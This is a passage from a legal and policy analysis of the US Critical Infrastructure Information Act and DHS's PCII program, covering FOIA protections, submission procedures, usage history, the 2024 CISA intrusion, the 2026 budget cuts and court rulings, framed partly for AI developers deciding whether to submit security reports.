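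The Court left open whether the government must promise confidentiality, so the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider any such promise as well as how the owner treats the information. A promise can be express, for example in a regulation or a notice on an agency's website, or implied from the way the agency has treated similar records. A company that keeps its security reports secret and gives them to an agency with a history of protecting such reports should now have a strong claim, and it no longer needs an economist to testify about its competitors.

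Exemption 4 still covers only trade secrets and commercial or financial information, a limit that the CII Act lacks. The Department of Justice's FOIA guide reports that in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington required information to be commercial "in and of itself", so commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough. In 2015 a trial court had let Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program because disclosure could affect them commercially or financially. That reasoning looks weaker after the 2023 ruling, whereas the CII Act expressly protects the submitter's identity. The trade-secret part of exemption 4 probably would not help, because the same appeals court limits trade secrets to information directly related to making a product.

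| | Exemption 4 since 2019 | CII Act |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the owner keeps private, perhaps with a government assurance | Non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure or protected systems, if voluntarily submitted with an express statement |
| Submitter's identity | Exempt only if it is commercial in itself | Protected |
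| Federal officials' choice to release | Exemption 4 permits it, though the Trade Secrets Act may not | Only for the Act's purposes or under its exceptions |
| Civil lawsuits | No bar on use | No direct use without the submitter's written consent |
| Regulators | No bar on use | No collateral regulatory use without written consent |
| State and local disclosure laws | No effect | Overridden for PCII that a state or local government receives |

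The grocery case also shows why officials' discretion matters. The newspaper argued that a victory for the grocers would only restore the department's freedom to withhold the figures, and that the department might release them anyway. The Court relied on the government's statement that it would not release them. A company that depends on exemption 4 needs the agency to keep supporting it, or enough money to continue the case alone.

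A statutory exemption can also fail if the statute doesn't cover the information. Before the dispute turned to exemption 4, the Department of Agriculture claimed exemption 3 under a law that protects certain food-stamp data, but a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the stores' figures. A company whose report turned out not to be CII would face a similar problem, but it could still claim exemption 4 because the regulation preserves any separate exemption.

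For an ordinary security report, the Act's FOIA exemption is more certain than exemption 4 but often leads to the same result. The Act's main additions are the bars on civil and regulatory use and the override of state disclosure laws, none of which the 2019 decision affected. The civil bar matters most to a company that has found a serious weakness and may be sued if someone exploits it before it is fixed. The regulatory bar helps a company with several regulators, and the override helps one whose information Homeland Security needs to share with the states. A company that worries only about a journalist's records request has much less reason to use the program than it would have in 2002.

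## How a submission is validated, handled and shared

A company gets the Act's protections only if it submits its information through the required procedure, most of which Congress left to the Department of Homeland Security to design. The department's rules, in part 29 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations, govern who may accept a report, how long officials have to answer the company, and who may read the report afterward. The department settled the main features between 2004 and 2006 and has changed them very little since.

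### The rules of 2004 and 2006

One long argument was about which officials could accept a submission. In April 2003 Homeland Security proposed letting companies give their information to any federal agency, which would forward it. An electricity company, for example, could have used its usual contacts at the Department of Energy. Twenty comments expressed concern about this idea and three supported it. Critics doubted that the department could extend the Act to information held by another agency, and they expected more leaks. The Department of Homeland Security's *Procedures for Handling Critical Infrastructure Information; Interim Rule* (2004), which took effect on February 20, 2004, therefore required companies to submit directly to the program's manager or to someone the manager had chosen. The department still liked its original idea and asked for more comments on how it might work.

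Nine commenters opposed indirect submissions, six saw problems with them, and five warned that a ban would disrupt the way they normally gave information to the government. Homeland Security compromised in its final rule, issued on September 1, 2006, after GAO, Congress's auditor, had urged it to set a deadline for finishing the rule. As the department explained in the Federal Register, trained federal employees outside the PCII Program Office, called *designees*, could accept and forward submissions, but in general only the office could decide whether a submission qualified. The final rule also introduced *categorical inclusions*, after a commenter suggested that the department approve a whole class of records once instead of reviewing every item.

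The 2006 final rule also dropped a paperwork requirement. Under the interim rule, a company had to state whether any federal agency required the same information and, if so, name the agency and the law. The change makes submitting easier for companies, but the program office may no longer learn that another agency holds the same document, perhaps under rules that allow its release.

### The 2016 proposals and the 2022 amendments

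In April 2016 the Department of Homeland Security asked the public how to modernize the program. Its *Updates to Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program* (2016) described a paper-based system with no automated way to collect statistics on submissions and no process for telling submitters who had looked at their information.

The department asked whether a company should be able to send many documents about one incident, over weeks or months, under a single express statement. It also asked about accepting threat data in standard machine-readable formats, extending categorical inclusions to state governments, and sharing PCII with trusted foreign governments. The office protects a whole submission once it validates it, so the department also asked whether someone should mark the parts that deserve protection.

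None of this led to a new rule. The comment period ended in July 2016, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (ANPRM)* announced that officials would start drafting a formal proposal. By May 2018 the update was on the department's long-term agenda, and Chemical Facility Security News' blog post *Spring 2018 Unified Agenda* (2018) described projects on that agenda as unlikely to advance in the foreseeable future. In September 2025 the blog found only one of the department's 45 active rulemakings worth following, a rule on reporting cyber incidents (Chemical Facility Security News, 2025). Because the blog had followed the PCII update in 2018, the update's absence in 2025 suggests that nobody was actively working on it.

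The December 2022 amendments were much more modest. CISA called them the "first-ever update" to the 2006 regulation, and most replaced outdated names and citations. One corrected a drafting error that seemed to require companies to provide two express statements with an electronic submission. Another added the word "calendar" to several deadlines, which was how the office had always counted them, according to the Federal Register. CISA has since been able to offer online filing without a new rule because the 2006 rule already allowed electronic submissions. But the regulation still lacks the larger changes the department considered in 2016, such as a single statement for a series of documents.

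### Filing a report

Suppose a port operator tests the software that controls its cranes and finds that an outsider could stop them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its test report must meet four requirements:

- The operator submits it voluntarily to the PCII Program Office or a designee.
- The submission is for one of the Act's purposes, such as analysis, warning or recovery.
- The report carries an express statement. The regulation supplies a sentence that the operator can copy, and similar wording is enough.
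- A signed certification identifies the operator, gives its contact details and confirms that the information is not customarily in the public domain.

A designee may work for CISA or another federal agency, but working for CISA does not by itself make someone a designee. If the port operator sends the report to a CISA analyst it knows, and the analyst is neither in the program office nor a designee, the report does not qualify until it reaches the program office or a designee.

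The operator can file online, by mail or by telephone. CISA's fact sheet, *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program*, describes a short online process in which the submitter completes both statements and uploads the documents. The regulation allows a "reasonable period" for the written follow-up to an oral submission, while CISA asks for it within 15 calendar days of a call. CISA also advises submitters to check with the office beforehand that it can accept the format.

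CISA's guidance also requires the submitter to own the information or represent its owner, which is not among the regulation's four requirements. A port can easily meet this condition for its own test report, but the condition is harder to apply to a researcher who finds a flaw in another company's crane software. The researcher may own the notes, but the software's maker might claim ownership of some of the technical details. Individuals can submit their own analysis of infrastructure, and industry associations can submit information on behalf of their members. State and local governments can also make submissions, but federal bodies cannot.

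### From receipt to decision

A report with an express statement is presumed protected as soon as the office or a designee receives it, even if the certification is missing.

The regulation sets these time limits, all in calendar days:

| Step | Time limit | Status of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Office or designee acknowledges receipt and assigns a tracking number | 30 days from receipt | Presumed PCII |
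| Office tells the submitter about a procedural defect | 30 days from receipt | Presumed PCII |
| Submitter corrects the defect | 30 days from receiving the notice | Presumed PCII, but the office may end this if the submitter misses the deadline |
| Office reviews the report | "As soon as practicable" | Presumed PCII |
| Submitter answers an initial refusal | 30 days from the date of the notice | Presumed PCII |
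| Office returns a rejected report | 30 days from the final decision | Not PCII |

If the port operator files on March 1 and forgets to sign the certification, the office should notify the operator by March 31. If the notice arrives that day, the operator has until April 30 to send a signature. The office can also add a missing label itself.

The acknowledgment confirms only that the operator's report has arrived. Validation comes later, and the regulation sets no deadline for it. A commenter on the interim rule asked for one, but Homeland Security refused in 2006 because it could not predict how many submissions would arrive. The presumption limits the harm from delay by giving the report the same protection that validation would. But the operator can't be sure that the protection will last, which could matter if it is deciding whether to send more documents.

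Delay may also cause confusion about unmarked documents. *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, a Homeland Security web page from 2016, said that information without the program's markings and identification number was not PCII. But the regulation, which has the force of law, protects a report from the moment it is received, before the office has decided whether to validate it. An official who follows the web page might handle an unmarked copy carelessly, so the operator has good reason to keep the tracking number with the report.

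If the office thinks a report does not qualify, it sends the operator an initial refusal. The operator can then supply more information or explain why the cranes count as critical infrastructure. The office also asks whether, if it confirms the refusal, the operator wants the report returned, destroyed, or kept by the government without the Act's protection. If the operator does not answer in time, the refusal becomes final and the office returns the report, or destroys it if returning it is impractical.

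This process is fairly generous to the submitter, because a rejected report does not simply stay in a public agency's files. One weakness is that Homeland Security declined in 2006 to require an explanation with every refusal, and part 29 provides no appeal against a final refusal. Another is that the government may hold the report for up to 30 days after the final decision, when the Act no longer protects it. If someone requested the report under FOIA during that time, the submitter could still claim exemption 4. The submitter can also withdraw the report at any time before the decision becomes final, and would be wise to do so if it expects a refusal.

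### Designees, categorical inclusions and loss of status

Only the program's manager can validate an ordinary report. A designee can accept the report, which starts the presumption of protection, and acknowledge receipt, but must then forward it. Before appointing a designee at another agency, the manager normally requires the agency to appoint an officer responsible for PCII and train its staff. The agency must also adopt measures to comply with the regulation and let the program office check those measures at any time.

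A designee has a much larger role under a categorical inclusion, in which the manager declares in advance that a certain type of CII is protected. The office or a designee then treats each item of that type as validated on receipt, without review, as long as the submitter provides an express statement. For example, if a federal agency regularly collected security surveys from ports, the manager could approve the surveys as a category. Each port would know before answering that its survey would be protected, and the agency could use the answers without waiting for the program office.

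In 2016, only federal bodies, or systems and programs supervised by a federal employee, could use categorical inclusions, and the manager had to appoint a designee before an agency could establish one. A company therefore cannot create a category for its own reports, though it could ask the program to create one. An inclusion would be valuable to an industry whose connection to critical infrastructure is uncertain, because the office would answer that question once for everyone. However, the manager can include only types of CII, so a court could still find that a category went beyond the Act. Without individual review, material that does not qualify is also more likely to get protection.

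Once the office has validated a report, only the manager can remove its protected status, and only if the submitter asks in writing or the office determines that the information was customarily in the public domain when the company submitted it. The 2006 rule removed the ground based on later reporting laws and another for information that was publicly available through legal means.

The remaining ground depends on timing. If a newspaper describes the cranes' weakness a year after the port submitted its report, the report is still PCII, although readers can use what they learned from the newspaper. The report would also remain PCII if the port replaced the cranes, because Homeland Security refused in 2006 to review protected information on a fixed schedule. The department reasonably argues that companies need a promise they can rely on, but a review after about ten years could release many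 old records that would be of no use to an attacker.

### Who may read PCII

After validation, the report can be kept on another federal agency's system, and the program can share it with state and local officials who protect infrastructure. Every reader must have the necessary training, duties and need to know, and people who are not federal employees must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. CISA also carries out background checks "to the extent practicable" and can waive them in an emergency. A state or local government normally has to make an agreement with the program before it receives anything. It must promise to use every available legal defense if someone seeks the information under local disclosure law.

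Contractors can read PCII because governments depend on them for much technical work. The manager, or the officer responsible for PCII at the agency concerned, must first certify that the contractor's work supports the purposes of the Act. The contractor's employees sign individual agreements, and the contractor cannot pass the information to anyone else without written approval. The contractor must also accept the program's requirements in its contract, but to avoid delay, Homeland Security's 2016 guidance allowed it to start reading before the contract was changed. A submitter worried about a particular contractor, such as one that also works for a competitor, might want to raise this with the office before filing.

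Every page of a PCII document must carry the program's name, and a paper copy must have a cover sheet even on a desk in a secure office. If an official writes a new document that quotes the port's report or would reveal who submitted it, that document needs the same labels and handling. A document that does neither is not PCII, so officials can use protected information to write something the public may read.

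### Warnings and penalties

Public warnings rely on this distinction. CISA can use the port's report to warn other ports, the makers of crane software, or the general public without the port's consent, though it may consult the port if there is time. Except in an emergency, only the Secretary of Homeland Security, CISA's director or one of two senior CISA officials can authorize a warning to the general public. They must consider the urgency and the possible harm, and take steps to remove anything that is proprietary or might identify the port.

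Removing a submitter's name is often not enough to hide its identity. If only three ports use a certain crane, competitors can infer from a precise warning about it that one of the three probably reported the problem. A vague warning protects the source better but may not help the other two ports find the fault. Frontier AI development has only a handful of companies, so almost any specific warning would raise this problem.

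Foreign governments can receive warnings too. The interim rule had a separate provision on disclosure to them, but Homeland Security removed it in 2006 after ten commenters objected that it might allow sharing without the submitter's consent. The department reported in 2016 that the program had never shared PCII itself with a foreign government, but thought it could do so through agreements.

The Act's criminal penalty discourages deliberate leaks by federal employees, but it does not apply to carelessness or to state officials and contractors' employees. The program's manager can apply a milder sanction to all three groups, barring anyone who misuses PCII from receiving it again. Anyone barred can appeal to CISA's director.

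Anyone with access must report a suspected leak immediately, and the program passes the report to the department's inspector general. If the manager or the appropriate security officer determines that someone has lost or improperly disclosed PCII, the program must also tell the company that submitted it. The program can withhold this notice if it might hamper the investigation or harm national security. The regulation sets no deadline for telling the company.

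### The intrusion of January 2024

These rules mainly apply to people with permission to read the information. In January 2024 an unidentified intruder got into two of CISA's systems through flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that CISA took both systems offline.

One of them was the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held information on facilities with dangerous chemicals. In a letter of June 20, CISA (2024) said the intrusion took place between January 23 and 26 and reported no evidence that anyone had copied data from the tool. But it warned that the intruder might have had access to facilities' vulnerability assessments and site security plans. These records were probably not PCII, because PCII must be submitted voluntarily and facilities submitted these under the Chemical Facility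 Anti-Terrorism Standards, a regulatory program with its own category of protected information.

The other system, the CISA Gateway, is more relevant. It is a collection of vulnerability assessments and tools for organizations that run critical infrastructure, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the intruder gained access to it. A CISA spokesperson had confirmed that the attack affected two systems, and BeyondMachines quotes a spokesperson as finding no evidence of data theft "from either system". In March 2025 Senator Charles Grassley was still asking CISA about the reported Gateway breach. His letter, Grassley (2025), raised the possibility that it had exposed critical information about how American infrastructure operates.

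The intruder reached a system that held infrastructure assessments, but there is no public proof that the intruder read or copied any of them. It is unclear whether the assessments were PCII, but they were at least similar to the information the program protects, and CISA was responsible for both. The lack of evidence of theft is somewhat reassuring, but how much depends on how well the systems recorded the intruder's actions.

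Part 29 requires the manager to set security standards for computer systems that contain PCII, in line with federal information-security law. The intrusion is a reason to doubt that such standards are enough to stop a capable attacker, since CISA itself advises others on computer security. A company would have to weigh this risk before sending a detailed description of its weaknesses, especially if hostile governments are its main threat. It could reduce the risk by leaving out details CISA does not need, such as passwords or exact instructions for repeating an attack.

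The company might also learn about an intrusion late, or not at all. CISA sent its letter to the chemical facilities almost five months after the attack. The PCII program has to notify the submitter only after an official determines that a loss or unauthorized disclosure "has occurred". If investigators can establish only that an intruder might have seen a report, as with the chemical records, this duty probably would not apply.

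## How much the program has been used since 2004

Three months after it opened in February 2004, the PCII Program Office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had received six submissions. At a briefing that May, the program's manager, Frederick Herr, said this was not necessarily bad news, according to Route Fifty's *Response slow to DHS protected info sharing*. His staff had worried that industry would send them a mass of data on the first day, and the slow start gave them time to adjust their procedures. Companies still had to send physical copies because the office had not decided what counted as an electronic signature.

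Submissions then arrived faster. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) reports that the office had received 289 by January 2006, which works out to about 14 a month after Herr's briefing. This was still very few for a program open to every power company, bank and chemical plant in the country.

### What GAO counted in 2006

GAO conducted its audit from May 2005 to February 2006. Its staff compared the CII Act's requirements with what Homeland Security had done, and examined how the office stored and tracked submissions. They also interviewed officials who had read PCII and groups representing potential submitters, such as the American Chemistry Council and the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for electricity companies. GAO did not describe surveying individual companies, so it could identify reasons for not submitting information but could not measure how common each one was.

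Of the 289 submissions, the office had validated 266 and rejected 14, an acceptance rate of 95 percent among those it had decided. It was still reviewing 8, and one submitter had withdrawn. Officials told GAO that the rejected submissions generally lacked an express statement or did not contain CII, even after staff asked for more information. Many of the validated submissions were assessments of individual sites in industries such as energy, food, banking and chemicals. The acceptance rate is a poor guide for an AI developer, whose connection to critical infrastructure is much less obvious than a pipeline company's.

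The office had trained about 760 people to read PCII, more than two for every submission, and roughly 650 of them were at Homeland Security. GAO found only a few cases in which the information had been useful to them. In one, Homeland Security's cybersecurity division received material that helped it investigate an incident, and its officials said the owners would not have provided the material without the Act's protection. In another, a state refused to share information with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) unless the agency could protect it. FEMA asked the state to submit the information to the program and later used it to develop general advice on dam security.

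These two cases are good evidence that the Act could persuade people to share information they would otherwise have withheld. But the National Security Agency used PCII only once, to research a cyber incident, and found that it had some value but did not change the agency's conclusions. Neither that agency nor FEMA planned to set up its own permanent PCII program. Homeland Security had not yet used any submission to issue an advisory, alert or warning, although warnings were one of the Act's main purposes.

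### Why companies held back

GAO found that Homeland Security had not told companies what information it needed. The Act's definition covers almost any weakness in almost any infrastructure, so a chemical company could not tell from it which information would help. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council had said in October 2005 that the government must explain why it needs the information it requests. Unlike most governments interested in receiving PCII, Maryland and California had officials who identified specific information they needed before they joined.

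Before submitting reports, companies also wanted to know how officials would use them. One Homeland Security official replied, in effect, that the department could not easily decide until it had more reports. The department's intelligence analysts did not consider PCII essential, because they worked mainly on immediate threats and PCII mostly described vulnerabilities. GAO hoped that more submissions would let the government produce more useful analysis, which would attract further submissions.

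Distrust also remained an obstacle despite the Act. A company could not control which federal officials read its report after submitting it. Under the interim rule, it also had to send the report to an unfamiliar office, even if it had worked with another agency for years. The program's manager thought letting other agencies accept submissions was too risky at that stage, since one improper release could ruin the program's reputation. Homeland Security had missed three deadlines in 2005 for its final rule, so companies did not know what the permanent protections would be. No court had ruled on the Act, and the program office expected companies to hesitate until one upheld it.

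Finally, companies could not see what they would get in return. GAO cited a council of industry information-sharing centers, which had argued that the benefits of sharing were hard to discern while its costs and risks were "direct and foreseeable". Companies hoped for better analysis of the threats to them, and small ones hoped for vulnerability assessments they could not afford themselves. But Homeland Security was not yet combining what it knew about threats with what companies told it about their weaknesses. An AI developer that found a gap in its storage would need this combination to learn whether foreign spies had found the gap too.

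### What Homeland Security changed

GAO made four recommendations and later marked all of them as implemented. GAO's web page on the audit gives these reasons:

| Recommendation | Why GAO closed it |
|---|---|
| Set a deadline for sending the final rule for review | Homeland Security issued the rule in September 2006 |
| Tell companies what information the government needs and how officials will use it | The program's website answered common questions about the information it collected and its uses |
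| Decide whether submissions would increase if companies could control who read them or send them to other agencies | The final rule allowed submissions through other agencies and introduced categorical inclusions |
| Encourage more users, for example by helping states share PCII with one another | The final rule made sharing between authorized governments easier, and the office had accredited four states |

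GAO closed the recommendations because Homeland Security had acted on them, so the closures do not show that more companies then used the program. The first change was an improvement because companies finally knew the rules. The website was a much weaker response. A chemical company cannot learn from a general description of CII which weaknesses officials are trying to understand, and that was the gap GAO had found. GAO's explanation of the third closure does not mention any control by the submitter, although in 2006 the office was considering letting companies name the users who should or should not see a report.

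### Where the count stops

GAO's total for January 2006 is the last clear count of submissions in the program's main public documents. A later budget paper or inspector general's report may contain another, but the figures in later Homeland Security and CISA notices mostly measure something else.

In a budget filing prepared in September 2007, DHS (2008) put the program's funding through 2006 at about $22.8 million, plus $3.6 million for federal staff. Divided among the 289 submissions GAO counted, the total comes to about $90,000 each. This figure is rough because the funding covers several months after GAO's count and paid for computer systems that could handle many more submissions, but it shows that the program was expensive to start relative to its early use. The program had 12 federal staff in 2007 and planned to hire six more in 2008.

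DHS also planned to survey people who read the submitted information. Its *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Program Survey* (2008) proposed questioning 400 government employees and contractors a year, for eight minutes each, about their satisfaction with the program. A separate filing, DHS's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, proposed a similar survey of PCII officers, who supervise the information at the agencies that receive it. Neither survey would have questioned companies, so even full results would reveal little about why owners did or didn't submit information.

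In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it had received submissions from all 16 sectors into which the government divides critical infrastructure. This is evidence of breadth, but the total could have been as low as one submission per sector. The department gave no total. The program's lack of automated statistics does not fully explain this, because GAO had found in 2006 that the office's database recorded each submission's date, submitter and validation status. Staff could presumably have counted the entries by hand, as they or GAO must have done that year. The department asked whether a new system should make the frequency and types of submissions more transparent, but it never published the rule it was considering.

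In June 2024, CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* estimated that 700 people a year would register for the PCII program's database or the CISA Gateway, which an intruder had reached that January. The previous estimate, for the Gateway alone, was 350. CISA attributed the increase to an awareness campaign and a change in the registration process, and it had also added users of the PCII database to the filing. The new estimate counts yearly registrations across two systems, so it can't be compared with the 760 people trained by 2006. It shows that CISA still expected people to want access, but it doesn't measure how much information the program held.

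### Reports that companies send and reports that officials collect

A count of submissions would need careful interpretation even if CISA published one today, because PCII reaches the program in two ways. A company may send a report on its own initiative, or officials may ask for information in a survey or inspection that the company is free to refuse. Both can be voluntary under the Act. A company that submits information unprompted must already believe the program is worth the trouble, while one that agrees to a free government assessment may want the assessment and accept the protection that comes with it.

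Officials were already prompting some submissions when GAO made its count. FEMA had solicited the dam information. The Food and Drug Administration planned to ask dairy plants about the safety of the milk supply and have their answers validated as PCII. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had developed a risk assessment method for Homeland Security that would let owners send their results to the program electronically.

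Homeland Security also used PCII protection in its own programs. One helped state and local emergency services catalog important sites, and another helped police plan security for the areas around high-risk facilities. The department's staff also visited facilities to assess their physical weaknesses. Categorical inclusions suit this kind of work well. CISA's *PCII Management System Fact Sheet* (2021) describes a system that manages them, so they were still part of the program 15 years after the final rule introduced them.

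Government assessments could easily produce more documents than companies submitted in the early years. After January 2023, CISA carried out more than 700 cyber assessments and nearly 1,300 physical security assessments for election organizations alone. That is about seven times the number of submissions GAO counted in 2006. CISA did not present these as PCII figures, and perhaps few or none of the results became PCII. The comparison shows only that one large assessment program could greatly increase the total, even if no company decided to write to the program office.

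Assessments are therefore the most likely source of any large growth since 2006, but this is an inference, because there is no later total. In January 2006, companies made little use of the program. There is no good evidence that this has changed for unsolicited submissions, but it may well have changed for PCII as a whole, because officials could have collected thousands of protected records.

There is some evidence that infrastructure owners valued the program more than the early count suggests. In 2016 AMWA, an association of large water utilities, told its members that the government and many stakeholders considered the program integral to sharing information about threats. A utility could hold this view because PCII protected its information during government assessments, even if it never sent an unsolicited report. An AI developer that submitted its own report on the security of its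 model weights would be making an unsolicited submission, the kind for which the public evidence is oldest and weakest.

### Competing explanations

Slow validation probably did not keep many companies away from the program at the start, although the regulation sets no deadline for a decision. In 2006, only eight submissions were waiting for a decision, less than three weeks' worth at the average rate of arrival. A pending report also has the same legal protection as a validated one. Delays may have become worse later, particularly if officials began sending large collections.

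The 2015 information-sharing act can't explain the early figures either, since Congress passed it more than nine years after GAO's count. It may have drawn some later submissions away from the program. A bank that wants to warn others about an attacker's internet addresses can use the 2015 law, and has little reason to prepare a PCII submission. The law is less suitable for a long assessment of a data center's weaknesses. Any submissions the program lost to the law are therefore more likely to be technical details of attacks than full security reviews.

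Industry groups are a more convincing rival, because they existed before the program. A representative of several industries told GAO that companies and government bodies had built relationships over many years and trusted one another enough to share information. However, an information-sharing group can itself submit CII to the program, so a strong group might increase submissions as well as replace them. Four industry organizations wanted their members to be able to submit through agencies they already knew. Homeland Security's decision to allow designees should have made this easier after 2006, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it did without later counts.

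Weak incentives best explain the program's low use. They account for both the companies' reluctance and the agencies' behavior, since FEMA and the National Security Agency found PCII useful once and still saw no reason to set up programs. Better legal protection would not have solved this, because a company that trusts the government to keep its report secret may still decide not to spend its engineers' and lawyers' time on a submission that produces no warning, analysis or help. Since 2019, the stronger exemption 4 has given companies one less reason to use the program.

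### The program's capacity in 2026

The program was still operating in July 2025, when CISA's *PCII Program Products Catalog* (2025) offered training for new users and program officers and required an annual refresher course. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* that CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff by August 2026, and that House Democrats had asked GAO to find out which capabilities the agency had lost as a result.

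The next cuts were to the assessments themselves. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reported on September 1, 2026, that CISA's regional staff would stop performing six kinds of free review, and he linked the decision to concerns about workload. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators* lists the six, which include reviews of how well companies could handle ransomware and other incidents, and a set of Cyber Infrastructure Surveys. CISA said it wanted to reduce redundancy and directed companies to its published security goals instead. Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, connected the decision to budget cuts. These explanations are compatible, since an agency with fewer people has more reason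 to look for overlapping services.

A water company can learn from published goals what good security looks like, but the goals do not include an inspection to check whether the company has it. Healey (2026), in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, argued that CISA had left infrastructure vulnerable and that something better had to replace the assessments. The effect on PCII depends on how much of the discontinued work supplied information to the program. If officials had been collecting survey answers as PCII, the program will now lose that source. All six services were cyber assessments, so ending them does not by itself stop CISA from collecting information on physical security.

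President Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). CISA has also started a yearlong review of its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). It is unclear how much any of this has affected the small PCII Program Office, whose work the CII Act and the regulation still require.

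The cuts at CISA do not weaken the legal protection of reports it has already received. They matter more to a company that wants CISA to analyze its report, compare it with other incidents or help test its defenses. Before sending anything sensitive, such a company should ask the program office who would read the report and whether they have time to act on it.

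## How courts have read the Act

In 2006 the program office expected companies to hesitate until a court upheld the CII Act. Twenty years later, only one appeals court is known to have interpreted the Act's protections in any detail, and it ruled against the party that relied on them. The other known disputes over PCII are a New Jersey records case and a federal discovery order. There may be more, because judges settle many discovery disputes in unpublished orders.

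### The Santa Clara County map

In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition asked Santa Clara County for its "basemap", a digital map that combined land parcels, streets, buildings, aerial photographs and property-tax information. The county sold this map and made buyers sign nondisclosure agreements. The coalition estimated that the parcel data alone would cost about $250,000. The county refused, citing its copyright and exemptions in state law, and the coalition sued in October.

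The county raised infrastructure protection only after that. In January 2007 it told the trial court that it was submitting the map to California's Office of Homeland Security as CII, and on appeal it argued that the federal department had validated the map as PCII. It mainly feared that terrorists could find weak points in the Hetch Hetchy water system's pipelines by combining the map, which was accurate to within a foot in developed areas, with public aerial photographs. The coalition's expert replied that the lines on the map marked strips of land wider than the pipes beneath them, and that anyone could find these strips in other sources.

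The trial court ordered the county to release the map. It asked why the assessed value of a house in San Jose should become secret because the county had included it in a submission about infrastructure. The county had also supplied the map to 18 buyers, three of them private, and the court doubted that it would have done so if it had serious security fears.

In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (McAdams, 2009), the county argued that federal law overrode California's disclosure law, citing the regulation's exemption of PCII from "any State or local law requiring disclosure". The appeals court unanimously concluded that the CII Act did not apply to the county's map, so it did not decide whether federal law prevailed. The Act blocks release under state law only if the information is "provided to a State or local government", and the county had made the map itself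 and sent it to the federal government.

The court therefore distinguished between those who submit CII and those who receive PCII from the government. A recipient must keep the information secret, but when the submitter holds it, "the nature of the information remains unchanged". The court knew of no earlier case on this part of the Act. It admitted that the sentence the county relied on did not make this distinction, but found it in many of the surrounding rules. For example, state governments "receiving" PCII must not share it, and the program can bar anyone who misuses PCII from "future receipt" of it.

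The court also pointed out that a government body holding PCII may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute crimes. If the county's own copy were PCII, the county could not have kept selling it, or even used it to assess property taxes. This argument is persuasive because the county wanted the secrecy of PCII without the restrictions. In a footnote, the court quoted the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who wrote that companies cannot use Homeland Security as a "black hole" for information that would otherwise have become public.

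The county also lost under California law. The court found that the public had a real interest in using the map to check tax assessments, permits and the distribution of public services, and that the county had not shown a greater need for secrecy. It also refused to let the county impose a license on people who obtained the map. It sent the case back to the trial court only to decide how much the county could charge for the copy. The county released the data later that year, according to the Wisconsin State Cartographer's Office's *Santa Clara County Releases Its Geodata* (2009).

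The decision left Homeland Security's copy of the map protected, and the appeals court did not say whether the department should have validated it. Courts outside California do not have to follow the ruling. It also has little direct effect on private companies, because state records laws generally apply to government files. The court's reasoning matters more to companies than the result, because a plaintiff who wants a company's own copy of a report could argue that submitting the report did not change that copy's legal status.

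### An earlier map in New Jersey

A similar dispute had begun three years earlier in Brick Township, New Jersey, when resident Robert Tombs asked the local water and sewer authority for its digital map data. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Utility uses homeland security law to keep data secret* (2005) that the authority had got around his request by submitting the data to Homeland Security. In *First Public Case of Critical Infrastructure Information* (2005), the Center for Effective Government called this the first public example of the law's use and noted that the township used the database for property taxes.

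An administrative judge put the case on hold until the department replied. In June 2005 the department wrote to the authority that the data was PCII and that the Act required its protection, according to Quimbee's *Tombs v. Brick Township Municipal Utilities Authority*. The judge then issued an initial decision, but in January 2006 the New Jersey Government Records Council took legal advice on changing it, including how the decision applied PCII status.

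The judge's decision is weak authority even in New Jersey because the council was considering changes. In its letter, Homeland Security told a submitter that the submitter's data had to be protected, at a time when the submitter was trying to withhold its own copy. If the department meant that copy, it then held the view that the California court rejected in 2009 and that CISA now rejects in its guidance.

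### Freedom of information and civil discovery

No court appears to have decided whether the CII Act qualifies as an exemption 3 statute under FOIA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the laws that courts have accepted, and it has no entry for title 6 of the U.S. Code, where the CII Act is. The list also leaves out laws that courts have rejected, but there is no known decision rejecting the CII Act. By comparison, there are four court decisions on the law behind Sensitive Security Information, a category for transportation security.

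The Act contains an express FOIA exemption, and the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information* names it as an exemption 3 statute. A requester would have little chance of persuading a judge that the Act doesn't qualify under exemption 3, and would do better to argue that a particular record is not CII.

A 2024 case suggests how that argument might go, though it arose under a different law, which protects the Defense Department's "critical infrastructure security information". According to Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024), a journalist had asked for records on the department's use of artificial intelligence, and the department withheld 5,000 pages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) declined to rule for either side because the department had offered only generalizations and had not explained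 which critical infrastructure the records concerned. A judge could also ask CISA which critical infrastructure an AI developer's report concerns. CISA would be better prepared to answer if the PCII Program Office had already reviewed the report, but the answer would still have to satisfy the judge.

Homeland Security's 2016 web page, *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, said that nobody had successfully challenged the program's protections in court and that some state opinions had discussed them as a "secondary issue". This is accurate in that no court had struck anything down. But the federal protections were the first of Santa Clara County's three arguments, and the county lost on them. The lack of successful challenges is also not very reassuring, because there have been so few challenges of any kind.

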